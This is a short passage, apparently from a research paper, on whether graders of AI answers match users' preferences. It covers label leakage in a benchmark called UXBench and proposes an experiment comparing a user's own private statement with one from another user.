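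The user's next message and the complaint are promising because they come from the user and concern the conversation being rated. They have mainly raised agreement among raters or changed a grader's verdict, and in Siro and colleagues' study they didn't reliably raise agreement. Testing whether they help a rater or grader match the user's preferences requires a separate rating from the user. In *UXBench*, many labels were inferred from what the user did next, so a grader that could read the next message would do well partly because it had seen the evidence behind the label.

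A fairer experiment would ask users to choose between two answers and say privately what they wanted. The tenant's statement might be as short as "I need to stay on good terms with him". Graders would then judge each pair three times: with no extra information, with that user's statement, and with a statement from another user who had made a similar request. If both statements improved agreement with the user's choice equally, the improvement would reflect only what people generally want from such requests. Any additional improvement from the user's own statement would reflect information about that person.
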